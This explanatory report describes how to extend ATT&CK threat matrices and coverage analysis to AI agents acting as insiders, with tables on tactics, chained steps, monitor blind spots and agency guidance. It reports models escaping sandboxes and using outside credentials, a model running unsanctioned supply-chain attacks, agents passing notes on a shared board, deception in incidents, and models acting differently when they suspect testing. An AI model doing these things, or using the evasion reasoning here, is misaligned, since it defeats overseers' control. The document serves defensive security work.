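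The rate at which models improve gives an estimate of how long a label will last. AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate, and newer models have since exceeded its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the nine months from March to December, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.2 if it doubled every 8 months, and about 3.8 if it doubled every 4.7 months. A company that reviews its matrix once a year will be using seriously outdated ratings for much of that time.

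As models improve, their capabilities also become harder to measure with existing tests. Zero Energy can no longer show whether a model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, except in speed or cost. METR staff reported the same problem with tests of AI research skills in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Measuring whether agents try

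Propensity can fall while capability rises. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The newer Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Yet Mythos 5.2 was better at hacking than Opus 5.5, rediscovering 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

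The fall from 39% is large enough to matter, but the gap between 3.3% and 3.1% is not, because reliably detecting it would take more than 100,000 scenarios per model.

The number also depends heavily on what counts as misbehaviour. The figures probably come from Siren, an Anthropic test described by O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Siren gives agents routine tasks and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. An analyst would start from the first behaviour when rating containment and from the second when rating Credential Access. Using the 3.1% figure for both would make the containment rating several times too low.

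The 3.1% and 39% figures are not rates for ordinary work, because every Siren scenario contains a temptation. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a week and one in 1,000 contains a similar temptation. The company should then expect 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.031 = 31 cases a week at 3.1%, and 390 at 39%. The one-in-1,000 figure is the least certain input, and the company would have to measure it for itself.

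Propensity also depends on how a company sets up its agents. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, including a description of the sandbox and its rules, cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A rating from a test without those measures may be far too high for a company that uses them.

The lower figures are only partly reassuring. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If some of the good behaviour came from that suspicion, the 3.1% figure is too low.

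The other reason is that propensity can rise from one model to the next. In 29.2% of AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on. It invented identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). AISI found that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

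The three ratings have to concern the same model, or at least the same kind of agent in the same setting. Multiplying the best available figures, such as a 100% success rate on Zero Energy and a 3.1% rate of misuse, would not describe any existing agent. The success rate comes from an OpenAI model attacking a network as instructed, while the misuse rate comes from an Anthropic model doing routine work.

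### Four tactics, rated

The table applies the three questions to four tactics. The dates show when the evidence was current.

| Tactic | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lateral Movement | High against a network with no active defenders (December) | Shown by the agents that attacked Hugging Face (July) | Unknown against an alert security team |
| Stealth | Weak (March), and due for a retest | Shown: 25 of METR's 44 incidents include deception | Low in those incidents if routine monitoring is running |
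| Defense Impairment | Weak (March), though a human researcher managed it | No effective attempt in METR's catalogue | Low if monitors read the agent's reasoning |
| Persistence of a rogue deployment | Enough for a small one, not a robust one (March) | No known bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios (March) | Low against a determined effort to shut it down |

The stealth ratings deserve the most suspicion. Many of the reassuring ratings elsewhere in the table depend on them, because every kind of safeguard works better against an agent that is bad at hiding. If an agent got better at stealth, the risk would rise in all four rows.

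The opportunity column can only be a starting point, because the public evidence comes from a few companies, usually unnamed. A company using the table knows its own permissions and monitoring and can test them.

### A chain of five steps

Most harms on a company's list need several tactics in a row. A small rogue internal deployment might take five steps: find suitable machines (Discovery), obtain a password (Credential Access), reserve processors (Resource Development), start the copy (Execution) and keep it running (Persistence). If the agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it completes all five with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. At 0.95 per step, the probability is about 0.77.

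Progress on long attacks can look sudden partly because small improvements at each step compound. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would imply a success rate of about 96% per step. Raising that to 99% would lift the completion rate from 30% to 72%.

In a real attack, success at one step is correlated with success at the others, because a model's ability to make a plan and keep track of it tends to affect every step. The Decoder notes that AISI's ranges cannot show whether a model fails for lack of hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a plan through a long attack. The next table keeps the average success rate at 0.8 per step and changes only how success at one step relates to success at the others.

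| How the steps are connected | Chance of completing all five |
| --- | --- |
| Each step is independent | 33% |
| In half of all runs the agent succeeds at every step; in the other half it has a 60% chance at each | 54% |
| A single cause, such as whether the plan is sound, decides all five | 80% |

Defenders can lower the figure. Suppose each step makes the security team more alert, so the agent's chance of success falls from 0.8 at the first step to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 at the later ones. The whole chain then succeeds about 7% of the time. A cyber range that doesn't penalize setting off alerts leaves this effect out, so multiplying its step-by-step results would overstate the danger in a company that responds quickly.

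Alternative routes raise an agent's overall chance of success. An agent with two independent routes, each with a 33% chance, succeeds 55% of the time, and one with three succeeds 70% of the time. Having two independent ways to do each step raises the chance further. If each way works 80% of the time, the step fails only when both do, so it succeeds 96% of the time and a five-step chain succeeds about 82% of the time. An analyst who rates only the most obvious technique under each tactic will therefore underestimate the risk, even if every rating is correct.

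Running many instances also allows more attempts. Ten independent attempts, each with a 33% chance of success, would succeed at least once 98% of the time. But ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake, which would make ten attempts little more likely to succeed than one, and each failure gives someone another chance to notice.

Routes that look separate may also share a step. If every route to a rogue deployment depends on the same approval for processors, and the agent gets past that approval only 10% of the time, its chance of success on any one attempt cannot exceed 10%, however many ways it has to complete the other steps.

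## Checking defences against the matrix

An agent's opportunity to use a tactic depends on the company's safeguards, which the company can check against a matrix one technique at a time. Security teams call this coverage analysis. Coverage is the share of the matrix's techniques for which the company has a working safeguard. Nearly all the difficulty in measuring it is in deciding what counts as "working".

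### Four entries for each technique

For each technique, the analyst writes down what prevents it, what reveals it, who responds, and when someone last tested those answers. A hypothetical AI company might have these entries in December 2026:

| Technique | What prevents it | What reveals it | Who responds | Last tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using another team's access key | Keys that work for one agent only | Login records that pair a key with the wrong agent | Security staff on call | October 2026 |
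| Starting an unapproved copy of a model | Approval for every job that loads model weights | A daily comparison of running jobs with approved ones | Security staff on call | Never |
| Sending data to an outside server | A list of permitted destinations | Alerts on refused connections | Security staff on call | March 2026 |
| Designing a safety study too weak to find a problem | Nothing | A second opinion on some studies | Nobody in particular | Never |

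A summary chart would probably show the first three techniques as covered, but only the first should be marked that way. Nobody knows whether the safeguard against the second works. The safeguard against the third passed its test before the current models existed, and capability ratings from March are already out of date.

A useful entry in the "who responds" column names someone who can stop the agent without asking permission, and states what should make them do it. Naming a responder is not enough. OpenAI's on-call staff responded to the June alert about the agents' message board, but advised that the evaluation could continue.

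A company also needs a rule for deciding which techniques count as covered. One reasonable rule requires that a safeguard has stopped or caught a current model using the technique in a test within the past three months, and that a named person can act on the result. Under that rule, the company in the table covers one technique in four.

### Ordinary measures and the May 2026 guidance

Most entries in the prevention column are familiar security measures. Many appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies want organisations to manage AI agents within their existing security frameworks, which supports extending ATT&CK rather than creating a new taxonomy.

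Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, applies mainly to Privilege Escalation and Collection. The agencies add that systems should check permissions each time an agent uses them, because a check made only at start-up can become outdated. They would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges.

Giving each agent its own identity makes Credential Access and Lateral Movement harder. Each agent gets its own cryptographic keys and a registry entry, and the company's systems refuse any agent or key not in the registry. This helps only with agents the company knows about. TechInformed cites a survey in which 82% of enterprises had found unknown AI agents in their systems, though Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey.

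Network limits and isolation restrict Exfiltration and Command and Control. The agencies recommend placing agents where they cannot write to the logs. In their example, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Without write access, it could not delete them, whether the idea was the employee's or its own.

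The last defences to check are shutdown and approval. According to TechInformed, the agencies want a human to approve actions that are hard to reverse and to review any request to delete audit records before it is carried out.

The guidance only partly fits an AI developer. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but a company whose agents write its training code has long used them for more than that. Most of their scenarios involve a person who misuses or hijacks an agent, although they also mention an agent that disables security updates because someone told it to maximise uptime. They recommend ATLAS for threat modelling, but it offers little help with an agent that has its own goal.

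### The ten practices of October 2026

The *Key Practices* that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October concern companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies link the practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk. The last column of the table shows one way to match the practices to ATT&CK's tactics.

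| Stage | Practice | Tactics it bears on most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Persistence, Command and Control, Exfiltration |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness | All, by settling who responds |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Execution, Discovery, Collection, Resource Development |
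| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Stealth, Defense Impairment |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Stealth, Persistence |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Execution, Impact |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming agent activity | Persistence |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Initial Access and Impact, where the victim is another organisation |
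| Report | 9. Notify government | None directly |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | None directly, though it gives other companies' matrices better evidence |

The first practice contains most of the preventive measures, including least privilege, a strict list of permitted network destinations and a means of stopping agents quickly. Companies should also tell agents the scope and limits of their task, discard infrastructure after a single use where possible, and confine communication between agents to intended channels. The last two measures directly address what happened at OpenAI, where agents left one another notes on a shared service.

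NIST, NSA and CISA single out channels for copying model weights and for running a model unmonitored. Those are the two forms of rogue deployment, so their recommended practices address the threat that Greenblatt ranked first. The agencies also tell companies to expect AI agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A safeguard that works only if nobody notices a misconfiguration should therefore not count towards coverage.

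The second practice includes drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, partnerships with external auditors, and a way of scoring severity. NIST and its partners list severity scores among topics for future work, so for now two companies could give the same incident quite different scores.

Johnson reports that the guidance also asks executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. The seventh practice would have mattered in July, when OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations and the agents soon had a new message board.

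### Harms the practices leave thinly covered

The practices are built around control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits. Sabotage through assigned work breaks no access rule, so least privilege doesn't prevent it. Monitoring for unexpected activity doesn't help much either when an agent deliberately designs a weak safety study, because designing the study is its assigned task. Good records would help an investigation, but someone would first have to suspect the study.

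Limiting who can write to training data protects it from most agents, but not from those whose job is to prepare it. Flawed code and skewed decisions present the same problem. Network limits can stop an agent from contacting strangers, but it can still talk a colleague out of a precaution.

These gaps are unsurprising, since the agencies set out to write guidance on incidents. A company has to fill them by checking the work itself. Suppose reviewers recheck a random 10% of safety studies and recognise sabotage half the time, so that each sabotaged study has a 5% chance of being caught. If an agent spoils 20 studies, the chance that reviewers catch at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If it spoils only the one study a release depends on, the chance is still 5%. Random checks are therefore a fair defence against diffuse sabotage but a poor one against targeted sabotage. Rechecking every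 study that a release decision relies on would raise the chance of catching sabotage in each of them to 50%.

### What 80% coverage can hide

Suppose a matrix has 25 techniques and the company has working safeguards for 20 of them. Coverage is 20/25, or 80%.

Techniques can also be weighted by the harm they could do. Suppose 24 of them get a weight of 1, and running an unmonitored copy of the company's best model gets 1,000, for a total of 1,024. If that technique is among the 20 with safeguards, the company has covered 1,019/1,024 of the weighted harm, or 99.5%. If it is among the other five, the company has covered 20/1,024, or 2%. Either way, the company would report 80% if it counted techniques without weights. The weights are invented, and there is no good basis for choosing 1,000 over 500 or 5,000, but any large number gives much the same result.

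Weights also don't account for how techniques combine. An agent can follow a route unimpeded only if none of its steps has a working safeguard. Five gaps on five different routes might therefore matter little, because each route also includes techniques with safeguards. But if the five gaps are the five steps of a small rogue internal deployment, the agent can complete it without meeting a safeguard.

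The chance that all five gaps make up one particular five-step route is higher than the 1 in 53,130 expected if gaps fell at random. In practice, gaps collect around techniques that resemble normal engineering, as most of those five steps do. Next to the coverage percentage, the analyst should therefore list every severe harm that has a route with no working safeguard, because a single one may matter more than the 20 techniques the company has covered.

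### Five monitors with one blind spot

Even a safeguard at every step may not be enough, because the safeguards may share a blind spot. Suppose a route has five stages and a monitor at each has a 0.3 chance of noticing the agent. If the monitors are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. If a shared blind spot means they either all notice or all miss, the chance is still 0.3.

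| Arrangement | Chance that at least one monitor notices |
| --- | --- |
| Five independent monitors | 83% |
| Four that share a blind spot and one independent | 51% |
| Five that share a blind spot | 30% |
| Six that share a blind spot | 30% |

The sixth monitor in the last row adds a green cell to the matrix but does not improve protection. Replacing one of five linked monitors with an independent one that is no better than the others raises the chance of detection from 30% to 51%.

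Monitors can share a blind spot because they read the same log or run on the same AI model. Sharing a model may be common. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the volume of data had led companies to rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their agents during tests. Johnson reads the October guidance as a warning against this, but the quoted sentence is about testing controls with people as well as AI. The May guidance addresses the problem more directly by recommending several independent monitoring systems that check agents' own reports against system logs, according to TechInformed.

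A company can measure how often its monitors miss the same attacks by running 100 staged attacks past all of them. If each of five monitors misses 70 attacks, and their misses are independent, about 17 attacks should escape all five. If 70 escape all five, the monitors are all missing the same attacks, and together they catch no more than one would alone.

When the fifth stage is the harm itself, an alert there comes too late to prevent it. Only the first four monitors can then warn in time, and even if they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%.

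### How ATT&CK coverage misleads in practice

Companies have used ATT&CK coverage as a score for years, so there is evidence of how well this works in practice. The most thorough study is *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024). The researchers examined products that watch individual computers for signs of attack. These products rely largely on rules, each of which describes a suspicious event and is labelled with an ATT&CK technique. In October 2022 the researchers collected the rules of three commercial products (867 from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk and 473 from Elastic) and compared them with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques.

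Carbon Black had at least one rule for 55% of the techniques, Splunk for 52% and Elastic for 48%. Splunk and Elastic rated many of their rules as low or medium risk, and busy analysts tend to leave alerts from such rules until last. Counting only high-risk rules, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black did not publish risk scores.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. For 21 of them, the known detection methods work badly, often because they set off too many false alarms. Thirteen of the 53 target something other than an individual computer. A vendor could write rules for these techniques anyway, which would raise its coverage but give its customers more false alarms.

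The average coverage figures understate how much the gaps matter for an AI insider. Even with their rules combined, the three products covered only 4 of the 9 Exfiltration techniques and 2 of the 7 Resource Development techniques. A company worried about rogue deployments needs to detect both kinds of activity, and would have to use its network and cloud records to do so.

Virkud and colleagues then checked whether different products used the labels in the same way. They found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that at least two products named in their rules. The products agreed completely on one of these threats, while for 19 (51%), no two products agreed on a single technique. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of the same network tool, but Elastic labelled it Command and Control and Splunk labelled it Exfiltration. An investigator's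 conclusion about the attacker's aim would therefore depend on which product the company had bought.

Some of that disagreement is harmless. Two products may watch for different things that the same hacking group does, and a MITRE staff member told Virkud and colleagues that diversity in labels could be a good thing. The disagreement becomes a problem when buyers treat the labels as a score. A risk assessment company told the researchers that its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure". MITRE's guidelines warn users not to treat the matrix as a bingo card.

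The figures are more than four years old, and both ATT&CK and the products have changed since. Later work suggests that the problem remains. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a method from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense that counts the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. If there are eight known ways and the company's rules detect two, its coverage of that technique is 2/8, whereas an ordinary chart would show the technique in green. In the example of 25 techniques, if there are eight ways of doing each and the rules detect two for each of the 20 covered, coverage drops from 80% to 40 out of 200, or 20%.

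The method also scores each signal on robustness, which is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid, and precision, which is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. For an AI insider, precision will often be the weaker of the two because so much of what the agent does is normal activity. The Center has automated the scoring for two common sources of Windows records. MITRE's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* applies the scoring to 144 public rules and also concludes that labels alone don't show how deep or good the coverage is.

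Coverage also shrinks after someone has measured it. When a rule raises too many false alarms, analysts usually add an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in some circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. They lasted just as long on rules that were the only coverage for a technique, and 84 of the 329 techniques in the collection depended on a single rule.

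The method for spotting exclusions is imperfect. When people checked the changes it flagged, about one in six were not exclusions. Sigma is also a shared library, so a company that uses it may have removed some exclusions or added its own. The finding is still worrying for anyone planning against an AI insider, because coding agents' ordinary work will set off many rules written with people in mind. The obvious remedy is to exclude the agents' accounts, but then the rule no longer detects the insider the company is worried about, while the matrix still shows the technique as covered.

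A practitioner with almost 20 years' experience, writing for the training organisation SANS in 2026, also describes teams that map their coverage without deciding what "covered" means, and rules that nobody has looked at for years.

### When to revise the matrix

Some changes should prompt a revision straight away:

- The company starts using a new model, or gives its agents new tools or permissions.
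- A control incident or near-miss occurs, at the company or at another one with similar agents.
- A safeguard fails a test, or someone adds an exclusion to a rule that is a technique's only coverage.
- The parent matrix changes. Sigma's maintainers had to relabel their whole collection in April 2026, after ATT&CK split Defense Evasion in two. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran avoided most of the trouble by tracking techniques by their identifiers, which survive a renaming of the tactics.

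NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a bulletin dated 2 November 2026, lists an update to the agency's main incident response guidelines as future work, along with evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. Work on dividing responsibilities could change who belongs in the "who responds" column.

If nothing on the list happens, a review every three months is a sensible minimum because capability ratings go out of date quickly. Reviewers don't need to redo every row and can start with the techniques that could lead to severe harms and the safeguards that have gone longest without a test.

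### What a reviewer should ask to see

In September 2026 OpenAI argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from the rewards its actions earn. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment incidents, and it concedes that the result will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. A coverage matrix could be one part of such a file. A reviewer who receives only the percentage should ask for the records behind it:

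- The test results for a few techniques that the reviewer picks, including which model played the attacker and what it was allowed to do.
- Every severe harm on the company's list, with its known routes and the safeguards on each.
- The harms that no technique in the matrix leads to, such as degraded research, and who checks for them.
- Which monitors share a log, a model or a supplier.
- All current exclusions that apply to agents' accounts, with the reason, an owner and an expiry date for each.
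- The name of the person who can stop every agent tonight, and how long it took in the last drill.

Picking the techniques at random matters because a company will naturally offer its best examples. If 4 of the 20 techniques marked as covered have safeguards that don't work, a reviewer who tests 5 at random has about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the four, and one who tests 10 has about a 96% chance.

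People disagree about who should review the defences. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend independent external auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident response firms. The two kinds of reviewer would probably find different faults. An incident response firm can recognise a neglected detection rule, while a group that studies misaligned AI is more likely to notice that the matrix has no row for badly designed experiments.
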